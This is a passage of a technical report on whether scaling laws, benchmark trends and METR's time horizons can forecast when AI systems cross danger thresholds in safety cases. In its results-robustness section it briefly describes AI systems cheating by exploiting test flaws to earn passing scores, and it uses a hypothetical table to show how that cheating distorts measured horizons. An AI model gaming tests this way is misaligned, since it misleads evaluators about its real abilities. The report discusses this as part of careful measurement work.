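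Pre-registration makes Delphi's result stronger evidence than a retrospective test with the same error, because nobody could have adjusted the equation to match the answer. But the result is for only one run, and the other six test runs seem to have gone less well. *Meta Models* (2026) reanalysed all seven and found that the Delphi team's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average. Delphi's 0.2% error is less than 0.006 for any loss below 3, so if both figures use the same measure of loss, the six smaller runs must have missed by about 0.02 on average. The measures may differ, because *Meta Models* averages the loss over a particular collection of test texts, while Marin's summary refers only to the "final loss". An error of 0.02 is still small, but it is more typical of the method than an error of 0.2%.

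The same reanalysis compares other ways of forecasting the seven runs. The basic scaling law missed by 0.149 on average, eight times as much as the Delphi team's forecasts. An error that large could move the invented benchmark score from 60% to anywhere between 38% and 82%. A network designed for small tables of data did best when it predicted the basic law's errors, with an average miss of 0.009. Its errors were 0.005 at 10²¹ operations, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. The last figure comes from a single run, but the jump suggests that a good result at 30 times the fitted compute does not guarantee one at 300 times. When the researchers instead left out each level of compute inside the fitted range in turn and predicted its results from the other levels, the average error was 0.004.

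| Loss forecast | Largest compute in the fit | Compute of the test runs | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | Up to 9.9 × 10²⁰ | About 10²² (3 runs) | At least 10-fold | 0.70% |
| Chen and colleagues | About 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.23 × 10²¹ (1 run) | 8-fold | 0.03 |
| Marin, largest run | About 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²³ (1 run) | About 300-fold | 0.2% |
| Marin, all test runs (*Meta Models*) | About 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²¹ to 10²³ (7 runs) | 3- to 333-fold | 0.018 |

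These results support forecasts of loss for a fixed recipe, with an error of around 1% when extrapolating ten-fold and occasionally much further. They are weaker evidence about frontier systems, because Delphi's largest run used about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute, and Chen and colleagues put the budget of a modern pretraining run at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times that of Delphi's largest run.

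### From compute to loss to accuracy

Forecasters usually predict the benchmark score needed for Forecast B in two steps. They predict loss from compute, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from the loss. Many forecasters replace the general loss with the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, since a system can improve at predicting web pages without improving much at algebra. Marin's version uses the probabilities of the answer choices for multiple-choice tests, and the loss on a reference solution for tests where the system writes its own answer.

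Chen and colleagues used a method of this kind for their 7.4-billion-parameter run. They predicted a score of 0.384 on CORE, a composite of benchmark tasks, and measured 0.387. Their forecast of the loss on the correct answers was within 0.002 of the measured value. The forecast of general loss had missed by 0.03, so predicting the answer loss directly worked much better here than deriving it from the general loss would have. A composite is also easier to predict than most of its parts, because an unexpectedly good result on one task can offset an unexpectedly bad one on another. This doesn't help a developer who wants to predict one particular ability.

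Predicting benchmark scores from loss is difficult because a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, only an exact match counts as correct, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. If that chance rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of a correct answer rises from about 12% to 82%.

| Chance of each token | Loss per token | Chance that all 20 are right |
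|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 67% |

The loss falls by less at each row, but most of the rise in accuracy comes in the last three rows. A forecaster whose pilot runs were in the first two rows would see scores close to zero. Forecasters use the answer loss because it falls clearly over those same runs.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) studied using five families of AI systems and twelve benchmarks. A system gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct choice a higher probability than each wrong choice, so its score depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, a small system might give the right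 choice 20% and the most probable wrong choice 15%, with the rest going to the other choices and to text that isn't a choice at all. A larger system might give the same two choices 30% and 35%. The larger system has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step used to convert probabilities into accuracy weakened the relationship with scale. To predict accuracy on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster would also need to predict how probability on the wrong choices changes. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes some of this noise, but not if larger systems tend to choose the same wrong answers.

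The second step can be hard to fit from a ladder alone. In Delphi, systems below about 10²¹ operations score near chance on the benchmarks Marin wanted to predict, and every run used for fitting is below that level. Marin therefore fitted the S-curve to a pool of AI systems from outside the ladder. This lets Marin forecast scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). But it gives up the control that makes ladders valuable, because the outside systems learned from different text and may score differently at the same answer loss. The next section covers further problems with trends that combine several developers' systems.

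### How many benchmarks scale predictably

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell, and this has become the standard evidence against forecasting benchmark scores. Of the other 28 tasks, nine showed no trend, seven were too noisy, six rose and fell, four got worse as loss fell, and two rose suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between systems. They compared systems trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The systems trained on RedPajama reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4's web text, but those trained on C4 did so when loss was measured on computer code. A developer with a single training recipe is less affected by this problem because all its pilot runs use the same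 mixture of text. It would still need to refit the curve from loss to score after changing that mixture, and to choose the text for measuring loss before seeing which choice gives the neatest trend.

The figure of 18 depends on a judgment by eye. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, objects that Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical threshold for calling a trend predictable. Robertson gave the same 46 plots to o3, an OpenAI system, with prompts that interpreted the definition differently. With a strict prompt, o3 accepted 3 plots as predictable. In three other runs, with prompts that followed the published definition more closely, it accepted 23, 24 and 30. The 24 and the 30 came from the same prompt.

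Robertson's experiment shows that the percentage is fragile, but it doesn't show that people would disagree as much, since his new raters were all AI systems. An AI system that classifies several plots differently between runs is also a poor test of whether the definition is clear. The results still agree on the worst cases. Even the most generous run rejected 16 of the 46 plots, including all nine with no trend and all four that got worse. On this evidence, about a third of the tasks were unpredictable on any reasonable reading of the definition, and most of the disagreement is about the noisy and sudden ones.

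As a remedy, Robertson suggests a numerical rule, such as requiring the curve to explain at least 90% of the variation in scores. That would make the count repeatable, but the count still wouldn't measure forecasting, as the basic law's 99.2% on Meta's grid shows. A developer would learn more from counting the tasks on which a forecast came within, say, five percentage points of a held-out score.

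### Fitting accuracy directly, with and without hints

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple challenge the view that benchmark scores can't be predicted reliably. They fitted accuracy directly to the training budget instead of predicting loss first. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors that compound between the two steps.

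Suppose, for illustration, that a system scores 50%, so the negative logarithm of its accuracy is 0.69, and that each ten-fold increase in compute halves that number. Under such a law, the score rises to 71% after one ten-fold increase and 84% after two, with no sudden jump. Forecasting this way works only if the pilots score well enough to show the trend. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to systems that already scored above chance. This restriction is sensible for a method, but it excludes the hard benchmarks that a developer would most like to forecast, on which its small systems all fail.

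Van Adrichem and colleagues try to recover a trend from those failures. They give a small system part of the solution and measure how its score changes as the help increases. One method gives the system the first part of a worked solution. Another gives it the whole solution with some words hidden. The third mixes the system's token predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" system that has been given the solution. All three methods start from the original benchmark with no help.

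They found that more help had much the same effect as more compute. With C for the logarithm of compute and H for the hint level, they fitted a single curve to all the results:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, F is the score at which failing systems get stuck, and L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is the number of powers of ten of compute that would have the same effect as one unit of hint. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, a hint level of 0.5 would have the same effect as about 32 times the compute (1.5 powers of ten). Once forecasters know this ratio, they can use the hinted scores of small systems to estimate how much compute large systems should need before their unhinted scores start to rise. They set H to zero to get the forecast.

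Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the idea on the Delphi ladder. Without hints, Delphi's systems scored near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² training operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every system from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upward scored above 7%. They then fitted the teacher version to systems trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and forecast the score of the largest system, which used a thousand times as many. The forecast was within three percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same systems' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and adding systems of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

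Across nine choices of which systems to fit, the teacher version missed by 3.3 points on average and by 6.6 at worst. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra systems so that they had three at every level of compute except the largest. With only the original run at each level, the average error rose to 10.2 points. A developer that trains each pilot once should expect an average error closer to 10.2 points than to 3.3, at least on a benchmark as hard for its pilots as GSM8K was for Delphi's.

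They also forecast scores for released families of systems, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition, and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Here they averaged the forecasts from the two methods that use no teacher. Across all families and benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary S-curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 systems predicted nearly 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by three points.

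Those comparisons make hinting look somewhat better than it is. The main results leave out pairs of family and benchmark in which every system scored above zero without hints, which is where ordinary extrapolation is most likely to work. The ordinary S-curve is also a weak baseline, because it uses only compute and unhinted scores. A comparison with a two-step forecast from answer loss would be more informative. The fits excluded the largest systems, but those systems already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues were developing the method, so the researchers could have seen which versions worked. For instance, the forecasts were poor when they used a teacher from within each released family. Recording a forecast for a ladder that nobody has finished training would show how much this matters.

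### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves, while Krajewski and van Adrichem and their colleagues measured how well fitted curves extrapolated, so the 39% and the 4.3 points measure different things. A forecast from a jagged trend can still be good enough for a coarse decision, and a smooth trend can bend just beyond the last pilot run.

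The tasks differ too. The systems in the study showed no trend on several of the 46 tasks, such as a set of questions about common misconceptions. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, which tend to become popular partly because they separate better systems from worse ones. Nobody knows which kind of task a new dangerous-capability test will resemble until several systems have been tested on it.

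Control of the recipe explains some of the rest. Lourie and colleagues drew on existing studies that trained on several collections of text. Two of these studies shared ten tasks, and three of those tasks showed visibly different trends in each study. One of the three was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which seemed to have no trend in one study because its systems covered too narrow a range of loss, though a wider range revealed one. Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, which removes another source of variation.

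The choice of measurement probably matters most on hard benchmarks. On Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues kept the systems, the test and the distance the same, and adding hinted scores cut the error from 13 points to within three. The small systems were evidently already developing the ability, but the unhinted scores were too crude to show it. A more sensitive measurement does not make every task predictable. If larger systems get worse at a task, or if their scores are unrelated to scale, it may only show the same irregularity in more detail. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice, and expect that better techniques could overcome some of the difficulties.

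### What the training ladders have not tested

All the ladder results above are for pretraining, the stage in which a system learns to predict text. Developers then usually train the system further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers or actions. Marin states that the Delphi systems had no such training. The Qwen and Gemma systems did, but van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the performance of larger members of a family from smaller ones that had also been trained further, so they did not predict how much that training would add.

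For Forecast B, this omission could cause a larger error than any discussed so far. Suppose the forecast for the planned run is 60%, the pretrained system scores 61%, and reinforcement learning then raises the score to 80%. The forecast was accurate for the pretrained system, but a developer who used it to choose which dangerous-capability tests to prepare would have chosen tests for a weaker system than the finished one. To forecast the finished system's score, the developer would have to give its pilots the same further training and hold out some of those results as well.

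The benchmarks also test short, self-contained answers. None of the ladder studies forecasts how well a system will use a web browser, run programs over several hours or break into a network, and none predicts a dangerous capability. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hinting could extend to longer tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the system finish, but they did not try it on safety tests. One obstacle is cost. They estimate that a single attempt at a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier system. The method also needs a verified solution to every problem, and writing out full solutions to some dangerous tasks would itself create a hazard.

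### Validation levels for Forecasts A and B

As before, NASA did not assign these grades. They apply if the developer has met the conditions for level 1 and has held out the largest runs in its ladder.

Forecast A earns level 2 for validation, with the held-out pilots as the representative systems and loss as the output. Level 2 also requires the comparisons to lie within the real system's range, but every pilot is smaller than the planned run. We interpret the range as covering the ratio of tokens to parameters and the text on which the developer measures loss, and we count the jump in size against the forecast under use assessment instead. A grader who included size in the range would award only level 1.

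Even if the developer defined the real-world system broadly, as everything trained with its current recipe, Forecast A would need more varied tests than most ladders provide to reach level 3. That level covers all important outputs, including the differences in loss between splits of compute if the developer is choosing between them. Videau and colleagues found that, at ten times the compute of the Farseer data, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters under the basic law differed roughly tenfold from the ratio under the Skaling law. Held-out runs at a single ratio would not show which law was right.

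If the developer's criterion for agreement allowed an error of 1%, the Skaling law's average error on the 112 runs would pass, but Chen and colleagues' single run would probably fail. NASA requires at least that the intervals overlap, so the developer also has to give an interval with its forecast. The section on stated uncertainty covers whether such intervals are wide enough.

Forecast B earns level 2 if some of the held-out pilots score clearly above chance and the forecast matches them. If the whole ladder is at chance, it earns level 1. When an equation predicts 1% for a system that scores 1%, a flat line would have matched just as well, so the match provides no evidence about where the curve will rise. Hinted scores could then help the developer make a better forecast, but they would not raise the grade by themselves, because the output that matters is the unhinted score. To raise it,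 the developer would have to show that a forecast made from hinted scores correctly predicted the unhinted score of a larger system trained with the same recipe.

Forecast B as it stands cannot reach Level 3, even with the broader definition of the real-world system. The important outputs include the score after any further training, and a ladder of pretrained pilots contains no measurements of that score.

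## Trends across published AI systems

Most published systems have had further training after pretraining, so a trend fitted to their scores includes the effect of that training, unlike a trend fitted to a ladder of pretrained pilots. But the forecaster doesn't control how the systems were built. Each developer chose its own text, network design and training methods, often without disclosing them, and an outsider can't rerun a system with one of those choices changed. Forecast C relies entirely on this kind of evidence.

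### How an observational scaling law works

Systems from different developers don't fall on a single curve of score against compute. BLOOM, an open system with 176 billion parameters, used 4.6 times as much training compute as the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 systems but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with the Llama system's 44%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected these figures in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. To account for such differences, their *observational scaling law* predicts a target score from a measure of general capability instead of from compute.

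The study used the scores of 77 pretrained systems on eight standard benchmarks. The systems came from 21 families, each a set of systems of different sizes from one developer. The study applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between systems as possible. One such sum, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasises mathematics and programming, and a third that mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%, so three numbers per system can replace the eight scores with little loss of information.

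Two equations connect these numbers, written S, to compute and to the target task:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{target score} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha)$$

In the first equation, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but each family f has its own slope θ and starting point ν. The BLOOM family got less capability from its compute than the Llama 2 family did. The second equation is an S-curve whose constants β and α are the same for every family, so the forecaster can fit one curve to dozens of systems instead of the three to five in a typical family.

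To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues expressed capability as the training compute a Llama 2 system would need to match it. On a word-unscrambling task, their fitted curve gives a score of about 9% for a system equivalent to 8.4 × 10²² operations of Llama 2 training, and about 43% for one equivalent to ten times as much.

The second equation needs benchmark scores from the same system whose target score it predicts, as Ruan and colleagues clarified two months after publication. Someone who has already run MMLU and a programming test on a finished system can use the equation to predict its score on a more expensive test. Before training, those scores don't exist, so the forecaster has to get S from the first equation, using a slope and starting point for a family that may be entirely new. Forecast C relies on the first equation in this way, and good results for the second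 don't show that the first will work.

### Held-out and registered predictions

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 systems that used no more than 8.4 × 10²² operations and held out the 30 larger ones. They concentrated on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump suddenly with scale. With many systems on the graph, the jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves, and the capability measures predicted the larger systems' scores much better than compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many systems below the original limit already had near-perfect scores. That made the test harder, but they adjusted it after looking at the data.

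Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on two benchmarks of AI agents, systems that take many actions in a row to complete a task. Agent performance is closer to what a danger threshold might concern, but the evidence is much thinner. The forecasts were accurate for the held-out systems, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. When they held out a fifth of the systems on the first benchmark, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the dangerous direction for Forecast C.

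Their strongest evidence comes from predictions about systems that were still unreleased. In May 2024 they published their fitted equations and promised to check them after four months. By September 1 they had collected 20 new systems from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any system used to fit the equations. By their account, the equations extrapolated accurately on the "emergent" tasks. Forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable, though "a bit off" for systems that answered without writing out their reasoning. The equations again did better than forecasts based on compute.

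In FDA's terms this is validation evidence, because the data are independent of the fit. It would be stronger if the registration had included a margin of error along with the equations, since without one a reader can't tell how large an error would have counted as a failure. Four months is also a short time, and many of the new systems were successors to families already in the fit, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and were probably trained in similar ways. Ruan and colleagues note that they mostly studied simple prompting and didn't cover fine-tuning or heavy use of computation when answering, both of which developers now rely on.

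### A boundary instead of an average

A danger threshold should be compared with the scores of the best systems rather than the average trend. If the typical system scores 50% and the best ones built with the same compute score 75%, a safety case has to address the 75%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this upper edge as the score that 98% of finished systems do not exceed at each amount of pretraining compute.

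The boundary is an S-curve. The fit penalizes a system far above the curve almost 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of systems lie above it. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

To test whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues sorted systems from a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each, up to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many systems in the next fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, but an error of two points can mean that 4% of new systems exceed the boundary, twice as many as expected. The error averaged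 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

The boundary moved on the MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. In a separate fit using parameter counts and release dates, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter system rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they estimated a rise from 15% to 52%.

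They also tested about 2,400 systems released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. The old boundaries still lay above nearly all the best scores. MATH was again the main exception, and its boundary rose mostly for systems with a lot of pretraining compute. This is compatible with the large gain at 13 billion parameters, because a small network trained on an enormous amount of text also uses a lot of compute.

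These tests do not cover the extrapolation on which Forecast C depends. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided extrapolating to larger systems by comparing periods only over ranges of compute that both periods covered, and the next frontier system will probably lie outside those ranges. A developer also cannot assume that its next system has a 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, because that figure describes a leaderboard full of amateur and experimental variants. A leading developer's flagship is much more likely than a random entry to be in the top 2%.

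### Why a trend can fail when training methods change

Compute correlates with scores across published systems partly because their developers worked in similar ways, and a system built differently can fall far from the trend. Microsoft's phi-1.5, trained on synthetic text, scored 44% on MMLU in Ruan and colleagues' data. The smallest Llama 2 system got the same score with about 72 times the training compute. The real difference in compute was smaller, because this comparison leaves out what other systems used to write the synthetic text. Phi-1.5 also did much better than the Llama system on programming but clearly worse on a test of common sense. A forecast based only on compute would have badly underestimated phi-1.5 on MMLU and programming.

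Compute also tends to increase along with other factors, such as better training methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that systems released in 2021, 2023 and 2025 used 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and scored 30%, 50% and 70%. The trend is a gain of 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If half of each gain came from better training methods, a system trained with 1 unit of compute and the methods of 2025 would score 50%, but the trend predicts 30%. No analysis of those three systems could reveal the mistake, because compute increased each time methods improved. A training ladder avoids this problem by holding the training recipe fixed.

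Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the danger is greatest on benchmarks where training after pretraining adds the most to scores. On MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, pretrained systems already scored close to the boundary for finished ones. On MATH and IFEval they scored far below it, and these were also the two benchmarks where the boundary moved. Because the horizontal axis counts only pretraining compute, a developer that shifts spending to reinforcement learning can raise its scores without moving right on the graph.

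Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary, and they suggest watching for an excess of systems above it and then refitting the boundary. This is a sensible way to monitor the field, but it doesn't protect a developer whose own system is the first to use the new recipe.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can also plot ability against release date instead of compute. The trend then combines the effects of compute, methods and investment, and the forecaster only has to assume that their combined pace will continue. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known such trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

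METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do them. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits an S-curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. The *50% time horizon* is the human task length at which the curve passes through 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, and the AI system usually finishes much faster than a human. The system's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that METR updates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

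Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading systems by release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which depends heavily on the line's starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for its original set of 170 tasks and an enlarged set of 228.

| Systems in the fit | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
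| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 with the enlarged set. Starting from there, the three doubling times in the right-hand column give horizons of 19, 37 and 93 hours a year later. If a safety case set a danger threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the two slower trends would put the next year's systems below it and the fastest would put them at more than twice that level. The slowest trend reaches 40 hours after about 19 months and the fastest after eight and a half.

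An earlier forecast gives some idea of whether to prefer the longer trend or the more recent one. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of seven months and suggested that it might have shortened to four in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system at the time, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged set. Opus 4.5 came out nine months later with a measured horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from 60 minutes, a four-month doubling time predicts about 285 minutes. A seven-month doubling time, based on the longer history, predicts about 146, less than half the measured value.

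The seven-month forecast would still pass NASA's minimum test of agreement. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Nine months of growth at the forecast rate would raise it to 78 to 258 minutes, which overlaps with METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Measurements this uncertain can hardly contradict any forecast, so passing is weak evidence in its favour.

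### Too few long tasks

The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had people complete only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. If those estimates were all double the true times, the strongest systems' measured horizons could be up to double their true values, while those of older systems would hardly change because they fail at much shorter tasks. Estimates that are too long would therefore make the trend look steeper than it is, and estimates that are too short would make it look shallower.

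When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the system fails. All three of the one-year forecasts above exceed 16 hours, so METR couldn't have used these tasks to tell which was right. Somebody has to spend days on each new long task to time it.

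The horizon also covers a narrow range of work, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that systems do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. A forecast of the software horizon is therefore relevant to a threshold for automated research or hacking, but has very little relevance to one for help with biological weapons. Under the ASME standard, this would count against the relevance of the quantity of interest.

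### Results robustness

Measuring a horizon involves choices beyond task lengths and start dates, such as the software used to run the tests, which METR also changed in its January update. On the original tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78, though all the new values were within the old error ranges.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that discourages extreme curves when data are scarce. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, according to a METR post that month on modelling assumptions. The January figures above predate it. Even a 20% reduction equals only about one month of growth at the fastest doubling time in the table, or two at the slowest, so the correction matters much less than the choice of start date.

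Cheating can matter more. An AI system sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs with automatic and manual checks, and human reviewers decide how to score them. A hypothetical system that makes 20 attempts at each task length shows how much the reviewers' scoring rule could affect the results.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures | Success rate if cheating counts as failure | If cheating runs are left out | If cheating counts as success |
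|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 7 | 6 | 7 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 32 hours | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20% | 29% | 50% |

The 50% horizon, read directly from the table, is 8, 16 or 32 hours, depending on how cheating is counted. None of these values is simply correct, because a system that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as failure can therefore understate the system's ability, while counting it as success can overstate it. The lowest and highest values are two doublings apart, or between six and thirteen months of progress at the rates above. A developer that wants to show its system is below a threshold has a reason to prefer counting cheating as failure, so a safety case should give all three values.

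NASA's results-robustness factor measures how well the forecaster knows how their choices affect the result, so a forecast can score well without being stable. If a forecaster has varied every important choice and found that the answer ranges from 8 to 32 hours, the forecast can reach a high level, because the decision-maker now knows how little to rely on it. A forecaster who reports only 16 hours and has checked nothing scores lower, even if 16 turns out to be right.

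The doubling times also illustrate why NASA asks for combinations at the upper levels. For systems since 2019, the change of tasks made almost no difference. For systems since 2023, it shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older systems such as GPT-4 and raised them for newer ones such as GPT-5. A forecaster who tested the effect of the new tasks only on the full history would have concluded that they didn't matter. (METR did not retest the oldest systems on the new tasks, which may also help to explain why the full-history figure barely moved.)

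METR's published work would score fairly well on this factor. Its researchers have compared results across different start dates, task sets, test software, success rates (50% and 80%), and trend shapes (linear, exponential and hyperbolic). Few forecasters who use METR's trend in a safety case are likely to include all these comparisons.

### Few independent models and little validation

METR's comparisons are unusual in a field with few independent checks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, examines forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.

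The review describes forecasting from compute as a young field with "few independent models and modelers". Single teams or individuals typically produce the influential forecasts, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. These criticisms apply most directly to models that estimate when human-level AI will arrive, sometimes from guesses about the brain's computing power. Scaling laws have had more scrutiny, as the work on the Chinchilla fit shows. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons are not independent of one another, because an error in METR's task times would affect all of them.

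Forecasts of human-level AI also have no track record, because the event hasn't happened. Forecast C, by contrast, concerns the next frontier system, so anyone who tests that system properly can find out whether the forecast was right. A developer could build up a record within a few years if it registered such a forecast before each release, along with the threshold and the test.

Sarma and colleagues still think trends are worth using. They rate the robustness of trends in training compute as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates for human-level AI as low. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts. They recommend treating forecasts much as military planners treat contingencies, preparing for any that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on the odds. A trend can help decide which to prepare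 for first. They would also set triggers for changing course, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks.

Another argument for trends is that the main alternative, expert judgment, has often been too cautious. Between two large surveys a year apart, experts' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and their median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These events are still to come, so the shifts don't prove that the earlier answers were wrong, and a few prominent forecasters have recently moved their dates later. Benchmarks give firmer evidence. MMLU was meant to stay difficult, but scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023.

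Both arguments support using trends to prepare early, but not using a trend to justify going without tests and extra precautions, as Forecast C does. If forecasters tend to underestimate progress, a forecast that a system will stay below a danger threshold deserves more suspicion than a forecast that it will cross the threshold. Forecasts used for planning also need less credibility under NASA's criticality matrix, because a planner who starts preparing too early can still consult other evidence before taking more burdensome steps.

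A widely followed trend can also affect the progress it describes. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which chipmakers turned into a shared target. AI developers could likewise aim for the next point on METR's line. The trend would then continue for a while because developers were working to continue it, so correct predictions for a few more systems would be weaker evidence that it would hold if their plans or budgets changed.

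### Validation and robustness levels for Forecast C

Forecast C earns level 1 for validation if the forecaster states which systems the trend covers, what must stay the same for it to continue, and why the published scores are relevant to the danger in question. A strict grader could give it 0 if the forecaster assumes training methods will stay the same when developers are known to be changing them. NASA has not endorsed this use of its definitions, for this forecast or the others.

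To reach level 2, the forecaster would have to fit the trend to earlier systems and show that it predicts the scores of later frontier systems within a margin chosen beforehand. Those scores would have to measure the dangerous ability, or something shown to track it closely. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the trend might pass this test on knowledge benchmarks but fail it on mathematics, so success on one benchmark wouldn't justify level 2 for another. The forecaster would also need comparable scores for many systems, but wouldn't have to test every one. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about a fifth of the full testing budget by selecting which systems to evaluate, and Ruan and colleagues obtained similar curves from 12 well-chosen systems instead of 47.

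The forecast as it stands cannot reach Level 3. To count earlier frontier systems as measurements of the real-world system, a grader would have to define that system as the whole frontier, regardless of each developer's recipe. That is a much looser class than one developer's runs with one recipe.

Forecast C earns level 2 for results robustness if the forecaster has varied a few of the choices behind it, such as the start date. Level 3 would take little extra work. The forecaster must vary the dates, systems and scoring rules both separately and together, and refitting the line takes minutes. The forecaster can't vary how each company trained and tested its own system without retesting it. If this shows that some reasonable versions of the trend cross the threshold and others don't, the robustness grade will still go up, and the developer will have good evidence that the forecast can't replace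 tests.

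## Tests of stated uncertainty

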